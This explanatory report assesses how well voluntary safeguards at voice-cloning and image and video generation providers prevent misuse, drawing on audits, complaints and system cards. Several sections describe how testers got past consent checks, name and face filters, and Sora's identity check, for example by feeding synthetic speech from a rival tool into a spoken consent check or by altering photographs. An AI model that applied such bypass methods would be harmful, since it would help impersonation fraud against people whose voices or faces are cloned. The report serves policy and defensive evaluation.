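# How effective are voluntary misuse safeguards at generative AI providers?

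## What safeguards do providers use, and what would count as working?

A voluntary misuse safeguard is a measure that a generative AI provider takes against abuse of its service without a specific law requiring it. A provider is a company that runs a model as a service and so controls who may use it and for what. Providers include firms that sell voice cloning, image and video generation, and chatbots. Their safeguards range from asking customers to tick a box to checking their passports. Governments deciding whether to regulate these firms need to know whether such safeguards prevent abuse, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as prevention.

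Voice cloning shows most clearly how the measures fit together. The software uses a recording of a person, often a short one, to generate speech in that person's voice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Criminals use such clones for an old fraud, the fake family emergency. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the non-profit product tester Consumer Reports, relays a New York grandparent's account. A caller who sounded like the grandson described a car accident at college, asked for $5,000 and begged the grandparent not to tell his parents. The grandparent went to the bank for the money and did not believe the teller who said it was a scam.

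### From sign-up to the phone call

According to Brookman, scammers in the vast majority of cases use commercial AI tools, many of them free or very cheap, rather than building their own. A provider therefore has several chances to interfere when a fraudster tries to make a call like that one.

The fraudster first opens an account, at which point the provider can run an identity check, for example by matching a government document to a live selfie. Banks must identify their customers by law, but voice-cloning firms mostly asked for far less in early 2025. Of six products that Consumer Reports tested, four required only a name, an email address or both. NBC Miami, reporting on the same test, said a custom clone cost $5 at one service, $1 at another and nothing at the other four. A small charge is useful mainly because the payment card ties the account to somebody. Brookman recommends that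 providers collect card details for this reason, though a stolen card ties the account to the wrong person.

The next step is the recording of the grandson, perhaps taken from a social media video. The weakest safeguard here is self-attestation, the user's statement that they have the right to use the voice. Consent verification is a technical check that the speaker has agreed. The provider may ask for a new recording of a set phrase, use speaker-matching software to score whether both recordings come from the same person, and add a liveness check to test that a real person is at the microphone. Four of the six companies in Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Some providers also block particular voices. ElevenLabs, a leading voice-cloning company, lists a block on cloning celebrities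 and other "high risk voices" on its *Safety* page. Such a block does little to protect a college student who isn't a public figure.

The fraudster then types what the voice should say, and a content filter can reject the text. Brookman wants filters that catch phrases common in scams. But "Grandma, I've had an accident" could equally be a line from a radio play. A scam may also need very little speech from the cloned voice. A mother in Minnesota told Consumer Reports that she heard her daughter crying hysterically, and that a supposed police officer then took over the call. In a case from Indiana, the caller did the talking and let "Nate" say a few words. If those callers used clones, a filter would have had almost no text to check.

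In usage monitoring, software and human reviewers look at what customers ask for and receive across multiple requests, and the provider can respond with a warning, a ban or a report to the police. Monitoring is most likely to catch misuse that forms a pattern, such as an account that clones a new voice every day and has each one plead for money. A single clone reading one short script looks like ordinary use. Staffing also limits what reviewers can catch. Five of ElevenLabs' 40 employees worked on content moderation in January 2024, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

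Once the fraudster has downloaded the audio, the provider can no longer stop the call, but other parties still might. In the New York case, the last barrier was a bank teller. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced the winners of a voice-cloning competition in April 2024, it sorted defences into upstream prevention, real-time detection and evaluation of existing recordings. It looked to phone companies and handset makers as well as AI firms, and concluded that no single solution exists.

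The provider can still trace audio by keeping logs, embedding a watermark (a hidden identifying mark), or running a classifier that estimates whether its own model made a clip. An earlier version of ElevenLabs' safety page described systems that trace generated content back to the originating account. In January 2024, a robocall in a cloned voice of President Biden urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary. The security firm Pindrop cleaned up a copy of the audio, and ElevenLabs' classifier rated it an 84% match with the company's own technology, Fortune reported. ElevenLabs banned the account.

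A robocall to thousands of voters leaves recordings for the provider to match, but a live call to one grandparent usually doesn't. Even a perfect match leads only to an account, so tracing is only about as reliable as the identity check at sign-up. None of these measures restricts someone who uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run beyond the control of the company that made it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the same international review, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in general capability.

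### How voluntary is voluntary?

When Consumer Reports publicised its findings, it wrote that no US federal rules specifically addressed AI voice impersonation. The safeguards above were voluntary in that sense, but general law still applied. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits business practices that cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC used it successfully against QChex, which let customers create cheques on any bank account number without reasonable safeguards to confirm that they controlled the account. Brookman argues that the same reasoning applies to AI tools. He adds that it falls well short of strict liability, since firms need only take precautions whose benefits exceed their costs. The FTC has warned that AI companies may in certain circumstances be liable for assisting illegal activity if they release tools without guardrails.

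It is less clear how much a provider has to fear from this. According to Brookman's figures, the agency had 1,221 staff for both consumer protection and competition in May 2025, down from 1,746 in 1979. It also cannot obtain statutory penalties for most violations of Section 5. State law can be more definite. California has enacted a statute that requires generative AI products to embed hidden identifiers in their output and offer a detection tool, which makes two common voluntary safeguards mandatory.

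Companies that a provider depends on can also put pressure on it. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models that depict real people, citing payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. NAAG's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025) announced letters in which 47 US attorneys general in turn pressed Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to act against deepfake pornography.

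Bad publicity can push providers to add safeguards quickly. In January 2023, users of the message board 4chan used ElevenLabs' software to make celebrities appear to speak racist and violent lines, according to the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Tool Misused for Deepfake Hate Speech and Fraud* (2023). Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) reports that by 1 February the company had announced it would remove free users' access to custom voices, launch a detection tool and ban accounts reported for harmful content. No law required these measures, but it would be odd to call them spontaneous. "Voluntary" therefore means only that no specific legal duty applied, whatever the company's reasons for acting.

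### Four meanings of "effective"

ElevenLabs says that it tries to "maximize friction for bad actors", and concedes that no safety system is perfect. Adding friction is a more modest aim than prevention, and a company could achieve it without reducing fraud much. A safeguard can block an attempt, make abuse harder without blocking it, help someone find the abuser afterwards, or reduce the total harm that people suffer. A measure may do one of these and fail at the others, so each needs its own evidence.

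Evidence on blocking comes mainly from audits, in which outsiders use a service as a customer would and record whether its safeguards work. The bypass rate is the share of test attempts in which a safeguard failed to stop the prohibited use. Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from public audio at six companies. A test of that size can expose a missing check but is too small to rank the checks that exist. Auditors also stop once they have their result, whereas a fraudster who is refused may try again or use another service. An audit of consent checks reveals little about monitoring, because a few harmless test clips give reviewers no pattern to notice.

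The useful evidence on how much money, time and effort misuse takes is the price of a ready-made verified account, the hours a skilled person needs to defeat a filter, and the number of new accounts an abuser opens after a ban. Britain's AI Security Institute measures how long its testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a chatbot's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, so the safeguards failed on the first meaning of "effective", though they improved greatly on the second.

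Knowing how much time or money it takes to get past a safeguard is not enough to tell how many abusers it deters. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that testers can quantify how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to relate the two in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Testers try to extract forbidden answers from a model, and the developer plots the requests they fulfil against the time they spend. The developer does not ban testers during the main test. Whenever a tester would have lost an account, the developer instead adds the time that a second team needed to get past the identity check. The developer then compares the total time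 with an estimate of how long would-be abusers are willing to persist.

That last estimate rests largely on expert judgement and seems to be the least certain of the estimates. Clymer and colleagues also focus on novices who attempt large-scale harm and spend more than two weeks on it. A telephone fraudster works for money and does so repeatedly, so how much added difficulty would deter one depends on how much the fraud brings in. The same reasoning applies to fraud, but the numbers would have to come from other sources.

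Evidence on whether abusers can be found comes from enforcement reports, in which providers publish the accounts they banned or referred to the police. These reports cover only the abuse a provider noticed, so a rise in bans could reflect better detection, more abuse, or both. A ban also does not identify the person behind the account. Someone who opened an account with a false name and a stolen card can start again under another name, while the ban is still counted as a success.

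Most people care about total harm, but the evidence on it is the poorest. US consumers reported more than 850,000 imposter scams in 2023, with losses of nearly $2.7 billion, according to FTC figures quoted by Consumer Reports. Those totals cover every sort of impersonation, with or without AI. The people who told Consumer Reports about hearing familiar voices on the phone could not know whether software had produced the voices, let alone which company's software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names embarrassment as one reason many victims report nothing, and finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime remains limited. Even a clear fall in reported losses would therefore be hard to credit to any one safeguard.

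Displacement, when abusers move to another service or tool because one has become harder to use, also makes a safeguard's success harder to judge. After Civitai's ban, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, another hosting site, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. Civitai's own figures could have shown almost complete success while the models stayed available on Hugging Face.

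### Ten tries at one check

A safeguard that blocks most attempts can still fail to stop most people who keep trying. As an illustration, if a check stops 80% of attempts, and each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, someone who tries once has a 20% chance of getting through. Someone prepared to try ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10).

Suppose each try costs $30, perhaps for a new account and payment card. A success takes five tries on average, so it costs $150 (30 ÷ 0.2). That makes the fraud unprofitable only if the average clone earns less than $150. If one clone in twenty brings in $5,000, the sum in the New York case, the average is $250 and the fraud is still profitable. If only one in fifty does, the average is $100 and the fraud loses money. The same check stops four in five people who try only once, out of curiosity or passing anger, so it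 can deter casual abusers while barely slowing persistent ones.

Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers who use prompt injection, inputs written to get round a model's safeguards, succeed about half the time when given ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. A developer could then truthfully advertise that its model resists about 93% of attacks, even though an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding.

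Independence is a strong assumption, and the true figure could be higher or lower than it implies. Suppose an audit finds a 20% success rate because a fifth of testers know a trick that always works and the rest never get through. The share who succeed would then still be 20% after ten tries, at least until the trick spreads. If each tester gets only one attempt, the audit result would be the same as if every attempt had an independent 20% chance. Abusers also learn from refusals, which raises the true figure, and providers can recognise a returning card, device or face, which lowers it.

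Layering safeguards makes misuse considerably harder and more expensive. A second check that independently stops 80% of what passes the first cuts the success rate per try to 4% and the chance of success within ten tries to about 34%, and raises the average cost of a success to $750. Bengio and colleagues describe this layering, or defence-in-depth, as the strategy that developers are adopting. It works less well when one asset defeats several layers, as a stolen identity may defeat both the sign-up check and later tracing. An effective identity check blocks some attempts itself and also makes bans harder to evade, so the abuser needs a new identity for every further try at the other checks.

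## Do consent checks stop people cloning a voice without permission?

Consent checks stop some people who want to copy a voice from a video they found online. In tests between 2024 and 2026, however, many popular cloning products had no working check. Some providers asked the speaker to read a statement aloud, but testers often passed this check with synthetic speech from a competitor that required much less. The protection one provider offers therefore depends partly on other providers' safeguards.

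### From a ticked box to a signed agreement

The weakest consent check is a tick box. In June 2024 Genny, the voice-cloning tool of a Californian company called Lovo, asked users to confirm that they held the necessary rights and would not use the voice to deceive. It then showed a form for the voice owner's contact details, which users could leave blank, according to Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*. A tick box cannot distinguish honest customers from fraudsters, because both will tick it. It might make a prankster hesitate, but PlayHT and Speechify had both suggested pranks as a use for their voice tools, as Claburn noted in The Register in March 2025.

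A blocked list is a real technical barrier, but only for the people on it. The provider compares each new sample with the voices of well-known people and refuses any that match. In June 2024 ElevenLabs limited its list to candidates in presidential and prime-ministerial elections, and only in the United States and Britain. By March 2025 the company described a list of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*.

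Some providers protect private individuals too, by requiring customers to record the voice live in the product instead of uploading a file. This prevents the simplest misuse, which is uploading someone else's recording, but a microphone alone cannot distinguish a live voice from a recording played through a loudspeaker.

A stricter check requires a spoken consent statement. The provider displays a text, the customer reads it aloud, and transcription software checks the words. Someone who has only a podcast interview with the target doesn't have a recording of those words. The check is stronger if the text changes each time, because nobody can then reuse an old consent recording. Consumer Reports recommends a unique script for each clone.

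A spoken consent statement alone proves little about whose voice is being cloned. A fraudster could read the statement in his own voice and then upload a recording of somebody else. A provider can prevent this by building the clone from the consent recording, so that the software copies whoever reads the statement. If the provider uses a longer or cleaner sample instead, it needs speaker matching to check that both recordings are of the same person.

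At some companies, people rather than software decide whether to allow a clone. Respeecher, which sells voice cloning to film and game studios, has customers fill in a contact form about the purpose of the clone and the person they want to copy, then requires a signed agreement. Proof News examined eight companies and found that only Respeecher seemed to verify permission, though it reported no attempt to get past the process with forged papers. Respeecher warns that a clone involves extra security checks and work by its developers, and may be costly. A film studio can work with this process, but it is hard to include in a $5 subscription.

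### How software compares two voices

Speaker matching begins with a neural network that turns each recording into a vector, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds. Developers train the network on many recordings from many people so that two clips of the same person give similar vectors, even when the words differ, and clips of different people give dissimilar ones.

The software then calculates a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. To get the cosine, it multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real systems use vectors with hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with two. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their score is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a score of (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0, which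 indicates no similarity on this measure.

Finally, the provider sets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the software treats two recordings as coming from the same speaker if they score 0.7 or more.

No threshold is free of errors, because a person's voice varies and some people sound alike. The software may treat two different people as the same speaker (a false acceptance) or reject a genuine speaker, perhaps because she has a cold or a cheap microphone (a false rejection). Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose 10,000 honest customers and 100 impostors use a service. A strict setting that wrongly rejects 3% of genuine speakers and accepts 0.1% of impostors would turn away 300 customers and let through about one impostor in every ten such groups. A lenient setting that wrongly rejects 0.5% and accepts 2% would turn away 50 customers and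 let through two impostors. The provider would quickly notice the strict setting's 250 extra complaints, whereas the impostors' victims are usually not its customers and may never learn which company's software copied their voices. Commercial pressure therefore favours the lenient setting.

Blocked lists can use the same kind of comparison, but a match leads to refusal, and the software has to compare every new customer with every name on the list. Suppose the chance of wrongly matching an ordinary customer with any one celebrity is 1 in 10,000. With 500 names on the list, about 4.9% of ordinary customers would match somebody if the comparisons are independent (1 − 0.9999^500). With 50,000 names, the provider would turn away nearly every customer unless it made the matching far stricter, which would let more celebrity voices through. That may be one reason why blocked lists contain only hundreds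 of names.

A more basic problem is that error rates for speaker matching usually measure how often one person passes as another, not how often synthetic speech does. Cloning software is designed to reproduce the same features that matching software measures, so a better clone is likely to score higher. A fraudster can make a clone with one company's product and have it read another company's consent statement, producing a recording with the right words and probably a matching voice.

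Speaker matching could even help the fraudster in this case. If the provider builds its clone from the consent recording, a synthetic statement produces a copy of a copy, which is likely to lose some quality. If the provider instead uses the statement only to check that the speaker matches, and builds the clone from a separate, genuine recording, a fraudster whose synthetic statement passes gets a full-quality clone.

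### Getting past the statement

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns for regulation of online platforms, demonstrated this weakness in May 2024 when it tested six of the most popular voice-cloning tools. Its researchers chose eight leading politicians from the United States, Britain and the European Union, and wrote five false statements, including an admission of election fraud and a warning to avoid the polls because of bomb threats. They asked each tool to produce every statement in every politician's voice, for a total of 240 tests. In 193 of them (80%), they got a clip that they judged convincing.

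That average combines very different results. Speechify and PlayHT produced a convincing clip in all 80 of their tests. ElevenLabs blocked 25 of its 40 tests, covering all five statements for each of the five American and British politicians on its list. The three EU politicians in the sample, including Emmanuel Macron, were not on the list. ElevenLabs blocked none of their 15 clips, and 14 were convincing.

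Descript, Veed and Invideo AI required a specific spoken consent statement as the voice sample. The researchers generated the statement with another cloning tool and got convincing clips in 99 of 120 tests (about 83%). The other 21 clips sounded unrealistic, and the center recorded no tests as blocked. Invideo AI at first refused the bomb-threat text for two politicians, but accepted it when the researchers entered it again. The consent statement therefore seems to have helped only by lowering the quality of some clones.

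These figures measure the consent checks less precisely than the number of tests implies. Once a tool has cloned a politician's voice, it can generate all five statements, so the evidence on consent comes from eight voices per tool, not 40 separate attempts. The researchers also judged for themselves which clips were convincing. Neither point changes the main result, because even a few successes show that the checks could not distinguish synthetic speech from a real speaker.

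Proof News found the same problem a month later. Descript and Veed both transcribed the customer's reading and compared it with the script, which blocked audio taken straight from the internet. Proof News reporters got past both checks with a synthetic voice from a different tool. Sabba Keynejad, a co-founder of Veed, called this "an unrealistic use case". He argued that anyone who intended harm would already have the clone they wanted and would have no reason to make another at a company that required registration.

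Keynejad is largely right about a fraudster who needs a few seconds of speech, but less convincing about people who want something the first tool lacks. PlayHT deleted free users' clones after an hour, and Speechify limited free users to 1,000 characters of text at a time. Someone who wanted a longer recording, or a video to go with the voice, might well have moved a clone from one service to another.

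He also concedes that Veed's check may only move abuse to other providers. The check can't make abuse more expensive than using the least careful competitor, which in 2024 was often free.

### The Consumer Reports audit

For its March 2025 audit, Consumer Reports chose six companies that offered voice cloning free or at low cost and had different safeguards against misuse. It chose them to cover a range of practices rather than to survey the market. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, the researchers tried to clone an employee's voice at each company, read the privacy policies and questioned the companies, not all of which replied.

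ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let the researchers clone the voice after they ticked a box or gave a similar self-attestation. Brookman told the Senate subcommittee that this was easy at all four companies, and that none of them had any technical means of confirming the speaker's consent.

Resemble AI required customers to record audio in real time for their first clone. The researchers got round this rule by playing a recording of their colleague. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), they noted that the resulting clone was not a "compelling" impersonation. This is why press accounts of the audit give different totals. Four products produced a usable clone from public audio, but five had a check that the researchers could easily get past.

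Descript, the sixth company, required a recording of a specific consent statement. NBC Miami called this "somewhat effective" and said it was hard to fake without a voice clone from another service. Consumer Reports saw that exception as a bigger weakness, because a customer could easily generate the statement with a different tool. The 2024 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate supports Consumer Reports' view, since its researchers had used this method on Descript and got convincing clips in 34 of 40 tests.

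| Tool | Check on consent | Convincing clips out of 40, Center for Countering Digital Hate, May 2024 | Consumer Reports, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | Ticked box | 40 | Cloned from public audio |
| Speechify | Ticked box | 40 | Cloned from public audio |
| Lovo | Ticked box | Not tested | Cloned from public audio |
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box, plus blocked list | 14 (25 blocked) | Cloned from public audio |
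| Resemble AI | Live recording | Not tested | Rule bypassed, but poor clone |
| Invideo AI | Spoken statement | 38 | Not tested |
| Veed | Spoken statement | 27 | Not tested |
| Descript | Spoken statement | 34 | Statement required; researchers noted it could be faked |

The audit used only one test voice, so it cannot show how well Resemble AI's rule works in general. A different speaker or a cleaner recording might have produced a better clone. For Descript, the audit shows that the statement prevented direct cloning from a public clip, which is probably how a casual abuser would start. The 2024 results cover an abuser who goes one step further.

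### Quick clones and verified clones

Several companies defended their practices when Consumer Reports wrote to them in November 2024. A Resemble AI spokesperson told NBC News that the company had "implemented robust safeguards" against deepfakes and voice impersonation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the company's consent check, which required a live recording but accepted an existing one, although the poor quality of the clone gives the company some defence.

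ElevenLabs replied that it already screened customers, blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures and used a "voice CAPTCHA", named after the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. It said it was also adding cryptographically signed data to its audio files to record where they came from. However, Consumer Reports had used ElevenLabs to clone its own employee's voice by ticking a box.

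The explanation seems to be that ElevenLabs sold two kinds of clone. Sam Sklar, a company spokesman, told Proof News in 2024 that customers must complete the voice CAPTCHA in the professional version, which cost $99 a month. Proof News had tested the $5 starter version, which required customers only to tick a box, and NBC's report on the later audit also gives a price of $5. The company could therefore truthfully list a spoken check among its safeguards even though customers of its cheapest cloning product never encountered it.

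The strictest check applied to the professional clone, which suits an audiobook narrator or an actor who needs many hours of good speech. A telephone fraudster needs that product least, because the $5 product is likely to be good enough for a few sentences over a poor line. The check may still have prevented other abuse, such as producing a whole audiobook in an actor's voice without the actor's permission.

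Of the publicly accessible tools that Proof News tried, only ElevenLabs offered a public classifier for recognising its own audio. The classifier rated a clip the reporters had made as 98% certain to come from ElevenLabs. Such a tool is of little use to someone whose voice has just been copied, because they usually don't know the clip exists.

Requiring every speaker to read a new statement aloud would exclude people who have lost their voice to illness and want to clone it from old recordings. These customers have perhaps the best claim to the technology. A provider could use human review for these cases, as Respeecher does with its commercial clients, but it would have to pay people to examine medical or family documents. The need for this exception doesn't justify letting everyone else confirm consent by ticking a box.

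### A gate that opens on a spoken sentence

In October 2025 the model-hosting company Hugging Face published *Voice Cloning with Consent*, which demonstrates how a provider could build consent into the cloning process. Its "voice consent gate" keeps the cloning model switched off until the speaker has agreed aloud.

The gate uses a language model to write two new sentences for each session. One gives consent and names the cloning model, while the other is about an everyday subject such as the weather and adds the wider range of vowels and consonants that the cloning model needs to copy the voice well. The speaker reads both aloud, ideally straight into a microphone with no option to upload a file. If speech-recognition software finds that the recording matches the text, the cloning model uses that recording as its sample.

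The Hugging Face demonstration uses a new text for each consent recording, so an old recording of the target will not contain the right words. It also uses the consent recording as the sample for cloning, so a fraudster who reads the text in his own voice clones only himself. Neither protection requires speaker matching, and Hugging Face offers the code for others to copy. A cheap, quick cloning service could include this check, since it takes only two sentences.

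Hugging Face concedes that the gate is "not foolproof", since someone could generate the phrase with another text-to-speech system. It suggests that later versions might check where the audio came from, look for signs of real-time capture, or compare the speaker's vector with a known one. Comparing vectors would be useful in a variant Hugging Face also describes, where the speaker consents to the use of other recordings, but it would probably do little against a good clone, for the reasons given above.

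A stricter time limit is unlikely to solve the problem either. According to Brookman, the latest tools can replace one voice with another while a person is speaking, so a fraudster could answer an unexpected prompt almost at once.

The consent check lacks a liveness test that can recognise synthetic speech, including speech from other companies' models. NBC News reported in 2025 that detection software often struggled to tell real voices from synthetic ones. Cooperation between companies could help. ElevenLabs has given Reality Defender, a firm that sells deepfake detection, more than 295 hours of synthetic speech, about a fifth of the firm's training data. Reality Defender called the effect transformative, but Biometric Update's account doesn't say how many clones the improved detector catches or how many real speakers it wrongly flags. As with speaker matching, making a detector in a consent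 check stricter would reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. The detector would also need regular retraining as new cloning models appeared, including open-weight ones whose makers have no customers to check.

### Speechify's script

Speechify is the best case for judging whether bad publicity improved a consent check, because outsiders tested the company's service in 2024, 2025 and 2026. On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, announced a complaint about the company to the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had prepared it with the federation.

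The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes tests of voice cloning on Speechify. The testers opened accounts in free and paid versions of the company's ordinary product and also used Speechify Studio, which offers better audio and more control over cloning. They cloned the voices of one private person and one public figure. The findings come from a complainant that wants regulators to act, and the complaint includes no answer from Speechify. However, it includes the testers' method and texts, so a regulator could easily check the central claims.

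In 2025, Consumer Reports found that Studio relied only on self-attestation. Studio later began asking customers to read a displayed script aloud, but it accepted a recording of different words when the testers played one. Customers could also skip the reading by uploading an audio file. The last step was still to tick a box, next to a name field in which they could type anything.

Speechify asked customers to read a consent statement aloud, but in the federation's test its software did not detect that the words were wrong. Comparing the words with the script is easier than detecting a synthetic voice, and Descript and Veed had been doing it since at least 2024. Without that comparison, the statement does not work as a consent check, though the prompt might discourage a customer who takes it at face value. The federation also argues that such a check misleads the public and so breaks consumer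 protection law.

The testers then gave Speechify the texts of four known scams. In one, the US Postal Service was supposedly holding a parcel over an unpaid fee of $1.45. In another, a boss stuck in a meeting asked an employee to buy five $100 Apple gift cards. In the third, a supposed tax official threatened criminal charges. In the last, a tearful grandchild had crashed a car, needed $5,000 for bail and begged the grandmother not to tell the parents. Speechify's cloned and ready-made voices read all four, and the federation reports no warning or refusal.

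Studio also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used it to produce the New Hampshire robocall message. Speechify had already failed to block Biden or any of the other seven politicians in the May 2024 test. In 2026, customers had to tick a box confirming that the voice did not belong to a celebrity or political figure, but Speechify evidently did not check the sample even for a voice as obvious as Biden's. ElevenLabs had been blocking his voice for two years by then.

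Speechify seems unlikely to have caught a busy fraudster later. Its terms provide for no systematic review of what users submit, and its moderation policy for Studio relies on reports from users, but the victims of scam calls are rarely Speechify users.

The complaint is weaker on cost and traceability. It describes fraudsters who leave no digital trail, because Speechify asks only for an email address at sign-up. But Studio's cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month, and the federation says Speechify bills the full year, $228, at once. That payment would normally leave a record, though not always of the right person. The federation also says a voice cloned in Studio worked in the free product, but it does not make clear whether the testers could have made the clone without paying. If they could not, Speechify had started charging for cloning since March 2025, when NBC News listed it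 as free, and the charge would have deterred some casual users more effectively than the consent check did.

According to the federation, Speechify did not reply to the questions that Consumer Reports sent before its 2025 audit, and it did not immediately respond to The Register when the audit appeared. In the autumn of 2026, however, it changed the rules for outside developers who build its voice cloning into their own software. Previously, developers could vouch for consent themselves by sending a name and an email address in a consent field. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the company switched this option off for everyone on 23 September and now rejects any request without a completed "consent challenge". Speechify has also begun to refuse cloning requests from some jurisdictions, judging location by the IP address of the server that sends the request.

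This is a larger change for developers than the script in Studio, because Speechify's system now refuses a request that offers only a typed declaration. It came two months after the complaint, which suggests, but does not prove, that the complaint caused it. The new rule applies to the developers' interface, whereas the federation tested Studio, where customers make clones directly. Speechify says that the new process "proves the speaker agreed". That claim would be justified only if the challenge compared the words and the voice, which Studio's script did not do, and also rejected a convincing clone from another company.

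## Do image and video generators protect real people's likenesses?

Some generators protect real people's likenesses, at least against ordinary users. In January 2026, reporters asked four chatbots to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every time, while Grok usually complied. Providers clearly can refuse such requests, so people's protection depends largely on what each provider decides to block. Determined testers have also got past the safeguards of the more careful providers.

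A voice-cloning company needs a recording of the person, so it can ask them to record a consent statement too. An image generator may not need the person to take part. If they are famous, their name can be enough, because the model learned their face from its training images. For anyone else, one photograph from social media will do. Providers also can't easily refuse to edit all pictures of people, since many customers only want to brighten a family portrait. Image-generation providers therefore usually try to block the kinds of images that few people would agree to, rather than check whether the person agreed.

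### Checking the request and the result

The simplest safeguard is a filter on names, though providers differ on whom they let users depict. *$PC^2$* (2026), a study of political images, found that Midjourney and Google's Nano Banana did not support a large share of political figures, whereas OpenAI's generators depicted more of them and relied on filtering the prompt. A name filter doesn't protect private people, because the model hasn't learned to link their names to their faces. Protecting them requires a filter on uploaded photographs, which can reject all realistic faces. A filter on sexual content protects more people than either, because it doesn't have to identify the person depicted.

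OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes three successive checks. A language model first checks the request. A second model then examines the text together with any uploaded images, and inspects the finished image before the user sees it. The last check is useful because an innocent-sounding request can still produce a prohibited image.

OpenAI tested this system with prompts it wrote to produce prohibited images. The customer would have seen such an image in 1.09% of all cases, 0.52% of sexual cases, and 1.64% of cases in a mixed group that includes compromising depictions of real people.

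These percentages make the filters look somewhat better than they are, because many of the prompts, including 74.5% of those in the mixed group, produced harmless pictures that didn't need blocking. Of the remaining prompts in that group, the filters missed about 6.4% (1.64 ÷ 25.54), compared with about 0.6% of the sexual ones. This difference is plausible, since nudity is visible in the image, while a scene may be compromising only because of who appears in it. The mixed group also contains religious satire and attempts to trick the system, so the figure for real people alone could be higher or lower. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, and an abuser who adapts after each refusal would probably get more images past the filters.

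Filters on real people's faces can be much weaker against specialists than against other users. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a test of the public-figure block in Google's Nano Banana Pro, using ten photographs. The generator refused every request with an unaltered photograph, but accepted 86% of requests after the researchers altered the photographs.

### Sora's opt-in likenesses

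OpenAI tried to make the use of real people's likenesses depend on consent when it launched Sora 2, a video model with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not generate videos of public figures from text, and the company restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people. It also blocked videos of any real person who had not opted in through a feature called "cameos".

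To opt in, users recorded their face and voice in the app. According to Colman's *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours*, they had to turn their head and say numbers for a liveness check, and confirm aloud that they weren't impersonating anyone. They then chose who could use the likeness: only themselves, people they approved, friends, or everyone (CCStartup, 2025). Filters on nudity, violence and some kinds of fraud still applied to the videos. In OpenAI's own test with hostile prompts, which measured the content filters and not the identity check, the filters blocked 98.4% of sexual videos that used a likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless ones.

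Colman runs Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection firm that ElevenLabs supplies with synthetic speech. *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reported that the firm's researchers impersonated chief executives and entertainers, and passed Sora's identity check with every likeness they tried. Sora blocked videos of real people except through cameos, so anyone who passed the check as a celebrity also switched off the block protecting that celebrity.

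Reality Defender sells a product that addresses the weakness it found, and it did not publish the number of attempts. Colman told Ostrovsky that "any smart 10th grader" could figure out the tools, while OpenAI described them as "a sophisticated deepfake system". Colman's account fits OpenAI's description better, because his team combined several kinds of software for each impersonation. The check probably stopped casual impostors but, like voice consent checks, failed against prepared ones.

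Safeguards also failed without an impostor. The actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice appeared in Sora videos although he had not opted in. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* reports that OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its safeguards after talks with Cranston and his union. United Talent Agency, which represents performers, demanded control and payment for its clients, according to MPR News (2025).

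People who did opt in sometimes had their likenesses used in ways they had not agreed to. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let everyone use her cameo, and a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only similar videos of women, which Notopoulos recognised as fetish content. Such videos need not contain nudity or violence, and the software developer Willison doubts that any classifier could prevent them, because the range of fetishes is so wide.

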